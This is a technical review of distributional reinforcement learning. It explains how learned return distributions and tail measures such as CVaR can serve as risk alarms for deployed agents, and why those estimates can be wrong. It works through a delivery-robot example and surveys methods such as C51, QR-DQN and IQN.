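# Learned return distributions as warnings of tail risk in deployed agents

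## What is a learned return distribution, and what does its lower tail say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each step the agent observes a state (a robot's position and camera image, say) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. The agent usually tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

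return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The return is uncertain in advance. A robot in the same state with the same policy can deliver its parcel on one trip and fall down a flight of stairs on the next. Most algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the mean return for each state and action. A distributional critic instead predicts the return distribution, meaning the probabilities of the different returns that may follow. The random return after taking action a in state s is usually written Z(s, a), and an ordinary critic predicts its mean.

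In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) plotted the returns that a distributional critic predicts in the Atari game Space Invaders. In the state they chose, three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The network assigned a significant probability to a return of zero for those three actions. An ordinary critic would have averaged losing and surviving into a single number. This is why someone might want to use the low-return part of the distribution to trigger an alarm.

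### Value at risk, CVaR and a delivery robot

Take a delivery robot at the top of a street. If it carries on with its usual policy, it earns a return of 10 with probability 97%. With probability 3% it ends up under a car, and the return is −90. The mean is

0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−90) = 9.7 − 2.7 = 7.

A perfect ordinary critic would output 7, a return that never actually occurs.

Finance has two standard summaries of the lower tail of a distribution. The first, value at risk (VaR), is a quantile. At 5%, it is the smallest return z for which the probability of ending at z or below is at least 5%. The robot has a 3% probability of ending at −90 or below, which is too low. The next possible return is 10, and the probability of ending at 10 or below is 100%, so the 5% VaR is 10. Somebody who watched only this number would miss the danger, although the robot crashes about once in 33 trips.

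Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of the probability. The whole 3% of crashes belongs to that worst 5%, and the remaining 2% has to come from successful trips:

(0.03 × (−90) + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = (−2.7 + 0.2) / 0.05 = −50.

*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general definition of CVaR at level α as the average of F⁻¹(u) over all levels u from 0 to α, where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. The quantile and CVaR behave differently as the level changes.

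| Level | Quantile (VaR) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −90 | −90 |
| 5% | 10 | −50 |
| 10% | 10 | −20 |
| 100% | 10 | 7 |

The quantile flips from −90 to 10 as the level passes 3%. CVaR slides gradually up to the mean.

The CVaR calculation includes the 2% of good trips because it averages exactly the worst 5% of returns. Averaging all returns at or below the 5% quantile gives 7, because that quantile is 10 and no return is higher. Averaging only the returns strictly below it gives −90. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR), pointed out that most definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. The robot's return distribution consists entirely of jumps, since each trip either ends in a crash or doesn't. Sign conventions also vary. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who built a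 method of portfolio optimisation around CVaR, count losses as positive numbers, so their 95% level corresponds to the 5% level here with the sign reversed.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Risk was an early reason for wanting these distributions. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, work they first presented in 2010, set out to learn the whole density of the return so that users could then apply whichever criterion they liked, value at risk and expected shortfall included. They fitted standard curves such as the Gaussian and the Laplace. Those have a single peak, so none of them could hold the robot's two separate outcomes. Their name for the rule behind the method, the distributional Bellman equation, has stuck, and so has the rule:

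Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′), where "=" means "has the same distribution as".

In words, the return from taking action a in state s has the same distribution as the reward for this step plus γ times the return from the next state and action. Equality of distributions is weaker than equality of numbers. Two fair dice, for example, have the same distribution even when one shows a two and the other a five. On the right-hand side, the randomness comes from the reward, the next state S′, the next action A′, and everything that happens afterwards.

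The equation lets a critic learn before a trip is over by bootstrapping, which means using its current prediction for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. The alternative is to wait until the trip ends and train on the total reward. Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that bootstrapping methods "learn a guess from a guess", a phrase Bellemare and colleagues quote.

For a fixed policy, the guesses converge. The same paper proves that applying the equation once to every state and action shrinks the largest error in the distributions by at least the factor γ. (The error here is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability that must be moved times the distance it moves.) The guarantee weakens when the policy keeps changing to follow the highest mean, which is how most of these agents learn. In the paper's counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0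 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both have mean 0, so some tie-breaking rules can make the learner alternate between them forever. The mean stays at 0 while the worst case alternates between 0 and −1, so a converged mean is not evidence that the tail has converged.

### Three ways to store and train it

A return distribution can have any shape, but a network can output only a finite list of numbers. The main families of methods differ in what those numbers represent.

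Bellemare, Dabney and Munos built C51, an agent that uses 51 fixed return values, evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum. The network outputs a probability for each. After a step with reward r, the algorithm takes the next state's distribution and moves each value z to r + γz. The new value usually falls between two of the fixed values, so the algorithm splits its probability between them, giving the nearer one the larger share. The resulting 51 probabilities are the training target, which the network learns as in a classification problem with 51 classes.

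Any return outside the range is counted as the nearest endpoint. The range used on Atari, −10 to 10, suited that setting. With the same range, the delivery robot's crash would be recorded as −10, and the 5% CVaR would be −2 instead of −50. Whoever sets the range therefore needs to know roughly how low returns can go before training starts.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the scheme by fixing the probabilities and learning the values, so the range of values doesn't have to be set in advance. Their agent, QR-DQN, extends DQN, the deep Q-network that had become the standard Atari agent with an ordinary critic. For each action the network outputs N values of equal weight, and training pushes the i-th value towards the quantile at level (2i − 1)/2N. With their choice of N = 200, the levels run from 0.25% to 99.75%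 in steps of 0.5 percentage points. The average of the lowest ten values estimates the 5% CVaR, and for the robot the estimate is exact, because six values at −90 and four at 10 average to −50. With N = 10, one of the settings they tried in tuning, the lowest level is 5%. The robot's quantile there is 10, so the stored distribution would omit the crash and even its mean would be 10.

The training signal is the pinball loss. Write u for the target return minus the current estimate, and τ for the level:

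loss = τ × u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u < 0.

At τ = 5%, the loss is 0.05 when the target is one unit above the estimate and 0.95 when it is one unit below. Because the loss weights worse results 19 times as heavily as better ones, training moves the estimate to the 5% quantile, where worse results are 19 times as rare. The QR-DQN paper gives the correct formula for this loss, but the sentence introducing it swaps the two weights. The variant with the best scores also smooths the loss near zero, so it learns only an approximate quantile.

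Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, write out in full a version of the algorithm that keeps a table of estimates instead of a network, and one update is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the critic stores four estimates per state, and those for the robot's current state are 2, 4, 9 and 9.5. The robot rolls forward, collects a reward of 1 and arrives at a wet ramp, where the estimates are −20, 5, 8 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the targets are 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, then 5.5, 8.2 and 10. For each old estimate, the algorithm subtracts the share of targets below it from its quantile level, multiplies the difference by a step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the estimate.

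| Level | Old estimate | Share of targets below | Level minus share | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 25% | −12.5% | 1.9875 |
| 37.5% | 4 | 25% | +12.5% | 4.0125 |
| 62.5% | 9 | 75% | −12.5% | 8.9875 |
| 87.5% | 9.5 | 75% | +12.5% | 9.5125 |

The target of −17 lies 19 units below the lowest estimate and moves it by about a hundredth of a unit. A target of 1 would have moved it just as far, because the update depends only on the sign of the gap. The effect of the ramp therefore takes many visits to reach the estimates even one state back. In one of Rowland and colleagues' examples, a chain of four states with five quantiles and a step size of 0.01, the estimates settled after around 6,000 updates. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the table version converges to an approximation of the true quantiles, and they bounded the error. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference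 Learning* appeared in 2026, so the theory is still developing.

QR-DQN uses a neural network and makes the same comparisons between every current estimate and every target. It computes the targets from the next action with the highest mean return, using a copy of the network that is refreshed periodically so that the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

The third family drops the fixed grid of levels. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the level τ as an extra input and so can estimate any quantile, such as the 5% or the 1.3%. Training draws one random batch of levels for the estimates and another for the targets, then applies the smoothed pinball loss to every pair. Eight levels in each batch gave most of the long-run benefit. To estimate the 5% CVaR,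 one draws random levels between 0 and 5% and averages the network's outputs. The paper used 32 draws when choosing actions. For the delivery robot, even a perfect network used this way would give −50 only on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 from the random draws alone. Evenly spaced levels would avoid most of that noise.

A basic quantile network can estimate a 5% quantile that is higher than its 10% quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later variants that force the quantiles to stay in order. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replace the list of quantiles with a generative model that turns random noise into samples of the return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), is the textbook on the mathematics of the whole field.

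### Why the methods spread

Methods that learn a return distribution spread because they raised average scores, and the tail had little to do with it. On 57 Atari games, with human performance set at 100%, DQN had a median score of 79%. C51 reached 178%, QR-DQN 211% and IQN 218%, and all three still picked the action with the highest mean. Rowland and colleagues list later uses of the quantile approach, including balloon navigation in the stratosphere, robotic manipulation and simulated car racing. Even *Value Flows*, which explicitly estimates the variance of the return, reports its main result as an average success rate, 1.3 times that of earlier methods.

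An agent that acts on the mean return can score very well on a benchmark even if its estimate of the 5% quantile is badly wrong. The score would not reflect that error, which matters to anyone who wants to use the lower tail as a warning.

The IQN team had the agent act on the tail in six Atari games by maximising the CVaR of the worst 10% of returns. This agent did clearly better than the ordinary version in Asterix and Assault, and somewhat worse in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The team left the reason open, but suggested that caution may keep the agent alive for longer, which earns points in many games. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) have since studied which objectives of this kind, including CVaR, distributional methods can optimise. Both studies used the tail to choose actions, and did not test whether it can warn somebody that a running agent is in trouble.

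### What kind of uncertainty the tail describes

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove. Even after a million trips down the same street, the robot would still crash on 3% of trips. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would reduce it. The C51 and QR-DQN papers both say explicitly that the return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, which they call "intrinsic" randomness, and leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

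A critic trained on too little data can make the tail look safer than it is. Suppose the critic was trained on only 20 trips. The chance that none of them ended in a crash is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If none did, the critic can fit its data perfectly by predicting a return of 10 with certainty, and its 5% CVaR will also be 10. The return distribution doesn't include this epistemic uncertainty, so it has to be estimated separately. One common way is to train several critics separately and measure how far they disagree.

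The spread that a critic learns depends on the learning method and on what the agent can observe, as well as on the environment. The Atari games in the C51 experiments are deterministic, yet the learned distributions were often close to bell curves. Bellemare and colleagues attributed this partly to discounting combined with the fixed grid of values. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot observe, so the predicted distribution had two peaks. One peak remained after the point had been scored, because the agent's input held no record of past rewards.

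### Even a perfect tail has a narrow meaning

Even if the critic's −50 for the delivery robot is exactly right, it is right for only one policy. Z(s, a) is the distribution of returns if the agent takes action a now and then follows its usual policy to the end. If a low reading leads a human to take over the controls, the −50 no longer applies, and it gives no information about how the human will do. If engineers retrain the policy, the old critic still describes the policy from before the retraining.

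The 3% figure is also right only for the streets, traffic and weather in which the robot gathered its data. Nothing in the definition adjusts it when the robot moves to a city with icy pavements.

The lower tail covers only the harms that the reward counts. If the reward includes damage to the parcel and the robot but not harm to a cyclist who swerves to avoid the robot, the tail estimate will leave out the harm to the cyclist. Designers of real systems often keep such harms out of the main reward on purpose. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard framework for chemical plants, where a temperature limit gets a separate cost function with its own threshold. A critic trained on the main objective would not predict overheating, so somebody would have to train another critic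 on the separate cost. Discounting also shrinks harms that lie far in the future. With γ = 0.99, a crash worth −90 that lies 500 steps ahead adds only about −0.6 to the current return.

The lower tail can also drop when no one is at risk. A robot that has to take a long, safe detour may get a return of 2 instead of 10, which lowers its whole distribution, including the tail.

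## How is a tail estimate turned into an alarm or a reason to abstain?

To build a monitor from a return distribution, a designer has to reduce the distribution to one score, choose what to compare the score with, and decide what happens when the alarm sounds. These choices matter even with a perfect critic, because two monitors that use it can give different results about whether the delivery robot is in danger.

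### Choosing a score

The most direct score is the probability that the return falls below some floor, such as 0. With a quantile critic, this is the share of stored values below that floor. For the delivery robot, which earns 10 or crashes for −90, that is six values out of 200, or 3%.

The same alarm can use a low quantile, because the 5% quantile is at or below the floor exactly when the probability of a return at or below the floor is at least 5%. Neither the probability nor the quantile depends on how bad the crash is. If a crash gave −900 instead of −90, the probability would still be 3% and the 5% quantile would still be 10, but the 5% CVaR would drop from −50 to −536.

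The spread of predicted returns can also trigger an alarm. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) switch a simulated car to a backup policy when the variance of its predicted returns reaches a fixed limit. But variance doesn't distinguish rare gains from rare losses. The delivery robot's return has a variance of 291, and so does the return of a robot that usually earns 4 and has a 3% chance of earning 104. Variance also falls to zero once a crash is certain, which would switch the alarm off.

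### Choosing what to compare it with

The simplest method is to compare the tail estimate with a fixed threshold, but the result depends on the scale of the rewards and on what the agent is doing. The robot on its safe detour is certain to get a return of 2, so it would trigger an alarm set to go off when CVaR falls below 5.

Subtracting the CVaR from the mean removes that false alarm. The gap is 0 for the detour and 7 − (−50) = 57 for the robot that may crash. But the gap is also 0 when a crash is certain, so this score needs a fixed threshold alongside it.

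A monitor can also compare the agent's best action with another one. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, screens for states where a critic predicts a genuine trade-off in risk. The score starts from the average distance between the two return distributions, quantile by quantile, and subtracts the difference between their means. Suppose the delivery robot can also stop and call a human, for a certain return of 5. In the worst 3% of cases the two options differ by 95, and in the rest they differ by 5:

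0.03 × 95 + 0.97 × 5 = 7.7, and 7.7 − (7 − 5) = 5.7.

The score is zero only if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Here it is positive, because calling a human is better in the worst 3% of cases and carrying on is better in the other 97%. The score fails as a danger signal when every action leads to the same crash, because it is then zero.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) compares actions without using the tail. It estimates a safety margin, which is the number of random actions an agent could take before its expected loss exceeds a tolerance. For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses, so a human who supervised only those moments might prevent about half of the losses. But the agent may be about to choose the right action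 even when the margin is small, because the margin measures only how harmful mistakes would be.

### Choosing a response

Stopping works well for a robot on a pavement but badly for one halfway across a junction. Asking a human takes up that person's time. Handing over to a fallback policy helps only if the fallback does better from the current state. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a wrapper that uses a threshold on the critic's estimate to determine when a fallback policy acts, and examines how sensitive the result is to the threshold and to errors in the estimate.

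The agent can also continue more cautiously, which makes the two uses of the tail harder to tell apart. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) uses a four-legged robot's distributional critic both to train a cautious policy and to estimate the current level of risk. A good result for the cautious policy would not show that the risk estimate works as an alarm, because the robot might simply walk more slowly everywhere.

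### Where the threshold should go

If failures and stops both have a price, the threshold follows from the prices. Carrying on gives the delivery robot 10 with probability 1 − p and −90 with probability p, or 10 − 100p on average. Calling a human gives 5. Calling is better when

10 − 100p < 5, that is, when p > 5%.

In general, the threshold probability is the penalty for stopping divided by the extra penalty for a failure, here 5/100, or 5%. At a crash probability of 3%, the robot should keep going. If the penalty for calling a human were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 1% and the robot should call.

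This is Chow's rule, from 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss is at least the penalty for abstaining.

The calculation assumes that the human always prevents the crash. If the human prevents only 80% of crashes, the threshold rises to 5/(0.8 × 100) = 6.25%. If the human prevents one crash in 25, it rises to 125%, so the robot should never call, however dangerous the street. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) includes the human's effectiveness in the decision. Its robot uses its own state and the outcomes of past requests to learn when to send an alert. The model treats the operator's expertise and the likely benefit of help, which a tail estimate does not include, as hidden quantities.

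Chow's rule compares two averages, so an ordinary critic is enough if the reward already penalizes crashes correctly. The return distribution becomes useful when the operator's penalties differ from the reward's. Suppose the correct penalty for a crash, including legal costs, is 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold for stopping is then 0.5%. An operator who can read the 3% crash probability off the distribution knows to stop, without retraining anything.

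The low threshold requires the critic to be accurate far into the tail. Even with 200 quantiles, a decision at 0.5% depends on one or two stored values. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimates and therefore inexact. However, the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 5%, outputs of 12% and 40% lead to the same decision, but confusing 4% with 6% changes it.

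The simple threshold compares stopping now with never stopping, so for an agent that can stop later, it triggers too early whenever waiting is safe and informative. Suppose the crash probability is 6%, just above the 5% threshold, and the robot is about to look round a corner. With probability 90% it will find the street clear. Otherwise the crash probability will jump to 60%, and the robot can still call a human. Calling now gives a return of 5, while looking first gives an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5.

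When people can't agree on how to weigh misses against false alarms, designers often set the threshold from data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity grid control, sets a threshold on an epistemic uncertainty score so that the fallback controller takes over in a chosen share, such as 95%, of held-out states classed as critical. This limits misses among those states but not the number of harmless states also sent to the fallback. Conformal prediction is a related way to choose thresholds that comes with a guarantee.

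### Remaining return and whole-episode return

A critic predicts the return from now on, but an operator may care about the return over the whole episode, from start to finish. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about risk. For example, two delivery robots are in the same state after 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. One has collected a discounted total of 20 since the start of the day and the other 40. The operator wants each robot to finish the day above 0. A crash that gives a return of −90 from this point contributes −90 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ −33 when discounted to the start of the day, so the first robot would end at about −13 and the second at about 7. Both critics output the same distribution, with a 3% chance of the crash, but that 3% is the probability of missing the target only for the first robot.

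To monitor the whole episode, then, the agent has to carry its past rewards along. Ávila Pires and colleagues do this with a number called the stock, which they add to the state. After each reward r, the new stock is (old stock + r)/γ. If the stock starts at 0, then after t steps

whole-episode return = γᵗ × (stock + remaining return).

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. The two robots have stocks of about 55 and 109, and a crash lowers them to −35 and 19. The signs agree with the direct calculation.

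Basing the alarm on the return for the whole episode makes sense for a trading account with a loss limit. For a robot that might hit someone, it is better to use the remaining return or a separate critic that predicts only collisions, because high rewards earned earlier in the episode would otherwise make the alarm less sensitive.

Discounting also limits how early a tail alarm can sound. If both of the robot's outcomes come at the end of a k-step trip, all its returns are multiplied by 0.99ᵏ, so the 5% CVaR becomes −50 × 0.99ᵏ. An alarm set at −20 cannot sound more than 91 steps before the end, even though the crash probability is 3% throughout.

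Discounting can cause false alarms too. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method in which a robot asks a human supervisor for help, defines risk as 1 minus the discounted probability of success. If an episode ends at the goal and γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a "risk" of 63%. One remedy is to choose the horizon explicitly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) lets users do this in both training and deployment with a critic that predicts unsafe events, although the critic's training labels still give nearer events more weight.

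### Why the best CVaR at every step can spoil the episode

Choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step, to improve worst-case outcomes, does not always give the highest CVaR for the whole episode. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows why with an example.

An agent moves right from state A. With probability 90% it receives 2 and the episode ends. Otherwise it reaches state B, where going right always gives 0, and going left gives 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. The agent's objective is its return in the worst 10% of episodes.

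Those are exactly the episodes that reach B. Their average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if the plan is to go left there and 0 if the plan is to go right, so the best plan is to go left. But an agent that applies the 10% CVaR again when it arrives at B considers only the worst 10% of outcomes from there, which average −2 for left and 0 for right. It therefore goes right, and the CVaR of the whole episode drops from 0.7 to 0.

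The second calculation takes the worst tenth of a worst tenth. Reaching B already puts the agent in the worst 10% of cases, so at B it should weigh all outcomes equally, which is a CVaR level of 100%. The correct level therefore depends on the path the agent has taken. Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that the level can also fall, making an agent that optimises the CVaR of the whole episode more cautious after a run of good luck.

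The same problem arises during training if the critic's targets are based on the next action with the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this standard method can converge to a policy that optimizes neither the CVaR of the episode nor nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next. Nested CVaR is consistent over time, but it can be extremely pessimistic. In an extended version of Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

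The established way to optimise the CVaR of an episode's return is to keep track of the reward accumulated so far. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the classical version gives the agent its whole learning signal at the end of the episode, and they rework it to give a signal at every step. Another proposed method adjusts the risk level at each step using a formula that splits CVaR over time. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a case where this method fails because different starting risk levels require incompatible actions.

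A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't choose actions, so it can avoid this problem until somebody acts on the alarm. At B, a monitor with a fixed 10% level would estimate −2 for the planned action. Switching to the safe action in response would produce the inferior plan. The operator may still want that if a −2 represents a real injury that the 2s earned in other episodes don't make up for.

### Checking after every step

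A running monitor checks its score hundreds of times per episode, so a 5% false-alarm rate per check means a higher rate per episode. If the checks were independent, 100 of them would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. Real checks are correlated, so the true figure is lower than 99.4%.

A much better bound holds if the score is an exact probability of failure. Let pₜ be the probability that this episode ends in failure, given everything observed up to step t. The sequence pₜ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. If the expected next value were 15%, the observations so far would already imply a 15% probability of failure, so a current value of 10% would be wrong.

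Now sound the alarm the first time pₜ reaches a threshold c. Among the episodes that reach c, at least a share c must go on to fail, because that is what the probability means. These failures cannot outnumber all failures. Therefore

share of episodes with an alarm × c ≤ base rate of failure,

so the share with an alarm is at most the base rate divided by c. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to 1939. It holds however often the monitor checks.

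If 3% of episodes fail and c = 30%, accurate predicted probabilities would trigger an alarm in at most 10% of episodes. In 1,000 episodes with 30 failures, that is at most about 100 alarms. If there were 200, at most 30 of them (15%) could have been followed by a failure, although the predicted probabilities implied at least 30%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the predicted probabilities must be wrong.

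Even a perfect monitor will raise many alarms that come to nothing. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, derived how often this should happen. If the probability moves smoothly, without jumps, the share of non-failing episodes that reach c is

(base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − c) / c),

which is 7.2% in this example. That makes 70 alarms without a failure and 30 with one. If the probability moves in jumps, the formula gives an upper limit.

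The study compared live win probabilities published by the broadcaster ESPN with this kind of benchmark. In 1,832 American football games, the forecasts passed. In 8,261 basketball games, they too often gave a high chance of winning to teams that went on to lose. The forecasts may have overreacted to events on court, though the study could not rule out quirks in the published data.

Three conditions are easy to break when applying the bound to an agent. First, nobody can act on the alarms during the test, because a person who prevents crashes lowers the number of failures. Second, the base rate has to come from the same conditions as the test. Third, the event has to stay the same throughout the episode. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, use the probability that a final outcome will land at or below a floor chosen in advance. For an agent,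 this means a floor on the return for the whole episode, including rewards already received. "The remaining return will be below 0" is a different event at every step, so its probability need not be a martingale. The bound does not apply to CVaR, because CVaR is not a probability.

A monitor that outputs 3% until the moment of the crash can pass the test because it is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives no warning. Foster and Stine add a second check that uses the whole path of the probability. The squared changes in the probability, added up over an episode, should average π(1 − π), where π is the base rate. For a base rate of 3%, this average is 0.0291. A score that alternates between 1% and 5% at each of 100 steps accumulates 0.16, more than five times as much. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) extend the idea to entire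 distributions and propose a statistical test for a series of forecasts of the same outcome.

Ville's inequality can also control false alarms when the score can't be trusted as a probability. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while the system behaves normally. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses this method to detect when a running system violates the assumptions behind its safety proof. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to the scores that a separate verifier gives an AI agent as it works, to distinguish successful runs from failing ones while controlling the false alarm rate. Such a test could also use CVaR if someone first learned how CVaR behaves in normal episodes.

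### When the tail adds nothing to the mean

Suppose the only reward is −1 for a failure, with no discounting. The return is −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its mean is −p. For the CVaR at level a there are two cases. If p is at least a, the worst share a consists entirely of failures and the CVaR is −1. If p is smaller, the failures fill only part of it, and the average is −p/a. Together:

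CVaR = −min(1, p/a).

An ordinary critic already outputs the mean return, −p, which is enough to compute the CVaR and every other score that uses only the return distribution.

| Failure probability | Mean | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.0099 |
| 3% | −0.03 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.0291 |
| 20% | −0.20 | −1 | −1 | 0.16 |
| 97% | −0.97 | −1 | −1 | 0.0291 |

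The tail scores are worse than the mean here. The quantile and the CVaR cannot distinguish a 20% risk from a 97% risk, and the variance is the same at 3% and 97%.

The delivery robot has the same problem if its returns are always 10 or −90. A mean of 7 then corresponds to a CVaR of −50 in every state, so an alarm set at −50 on the CVaR would sound in the same places as one set at 7 on an ordinary critic's mean. The CVaR drops further than the mean only because its scale is different. *RACER* (2024), a method for fast driving with fewer crashes, reports that before a failure the mean return stayed relatively high while the CVaR fell sharply. Whether the CVaR was the better alarm depends on how much the mean also moves for harmless reasons.

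The tail adds information when states with the same mean can have different tails, which depends on the reward. This happens if success is worth different amounts in different places. A slow but safe street that always returns 7 has the same mean as the dangerous street, but its 5% CVaR is 7 instead of −50. It also happens if failures differ in severity. If the robot earns 10 on a street with probability 70%, and otherwise loses a parcel and earns 0, the mean is again 7, but the 5% CVaR is 0.

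Discounting has a similar effect even when the only reward is −1 for failure. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 229 steps away and a 10% chance of immediate failure both have a mean return of −0.1. Their 5% CVaRs are −0.1 and −1, so CVaR distinguishes the remote failure from the imminent one, but it is milder for the agent that is certain to fail.

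## Why can the learned tail be wrong even in familiar conditions?

A trained critic's distribution is usually incorrect, even on the streets where the robot gathered its data, though the calculations so far mostly assumed it was correct. Some errors make the tail look too safe and others make it look too dangerous, so an operator can't correct for them by always shifting the estimate in the same direction.

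### Too few quantiles

A critic with N equally weighted quantiles can only store crash probabilities that are multiples of 1/N. With QR-DQN's spacing, even a perfectly trained critic would round the delivery robot's 3% crash probability to the nearest multiple.

| Quantiles | Lowest level | Stored crash probability | Mean | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5% | 5 | −90 |
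| 40 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 7.5 | −40 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 3% | 7 | −50 |

Only the last row is correct. The 10-quantile critic misses the crash entirely, and the 20-quantile critic overstates it enough to set off a false alarm at a threshold of −60.

Placing the values better doesn't solve this. With ten values, the lowest one covers the worst 10% of outcomes, so the critic's 3% CVaR and 10% CVaR are equal. The true figures are −90 at 3% and −20 at 10%, so even the best compromise, −55, is wrong by 35 at both levels. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any critic that stores equally weighted values, regardless of the loss used to train it.

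Haußmann and Kandemir also tested such critics on a task in which a risky action leads to a catastrophe with a small probability p. When p was 0.5% and the catastrophe came two steps later, critics with 128 values misjudged its probability by a factor of more than 100. They needed about 10/p values, or 2,000 here, to locate the catastrophe. Haußmann and Kandemir's own method, which learns a smooth density and draws samples from it, was off by only about 17% on the probability. But a competing method with 2,048 values was much better at estimating how bad the catastrophe was. Sampling from the density also fails when returns take only a few exact values, as the delivery robot's do.

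### Rounding again at every step

Bootstrapping repeats the rounding at every state. Suppose a robot with a 20-quantile critic is at a junction. It has a 60% chance of turning into the dangerous street, and otherwise it takes a safe street that always returns 10. Ignoring discounting, the true crash probability at the junction is 0.6 × 3% = 1.8%. But the critic stores 5% for the dangerous street, so the training target at the junction has a crash probability of 0.6 × 5% = 3%, which the critic again rounds up to 5%.

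If there are five such junctions in a row, the true probability at the first is 0.2%, but the critic still stores 5%. If the robot instead turns into the dangerous street with probability 40%, the target contains 0.4 × 5% = 2%, which rounds down to zero. The critic then stores zero at the junction just before the street, where the true probability is 1.2%.

More training would not help, because training settles on these values. The convergence proof by Rowland and colleagues concerns this kind of endpoint, a distribution that stays the same after a bootstrapping step followed by a rounding step (the projection). This distribution is generally not the true return distribution.

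The learned tail can be wrong because the quantiles at the next states don't contain enough information to compute the quantiles at the current state. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics "Bellman closed" if its values at the next states are enough to compute its values at the current one. The mean is Bellman closed, and so is the mean together with the variance, but a finite set of quantiles is not. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that adding other statistics to the quantiles cannot fix this, and *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that IQN has the same limitation even though it can estimate any quantile level.

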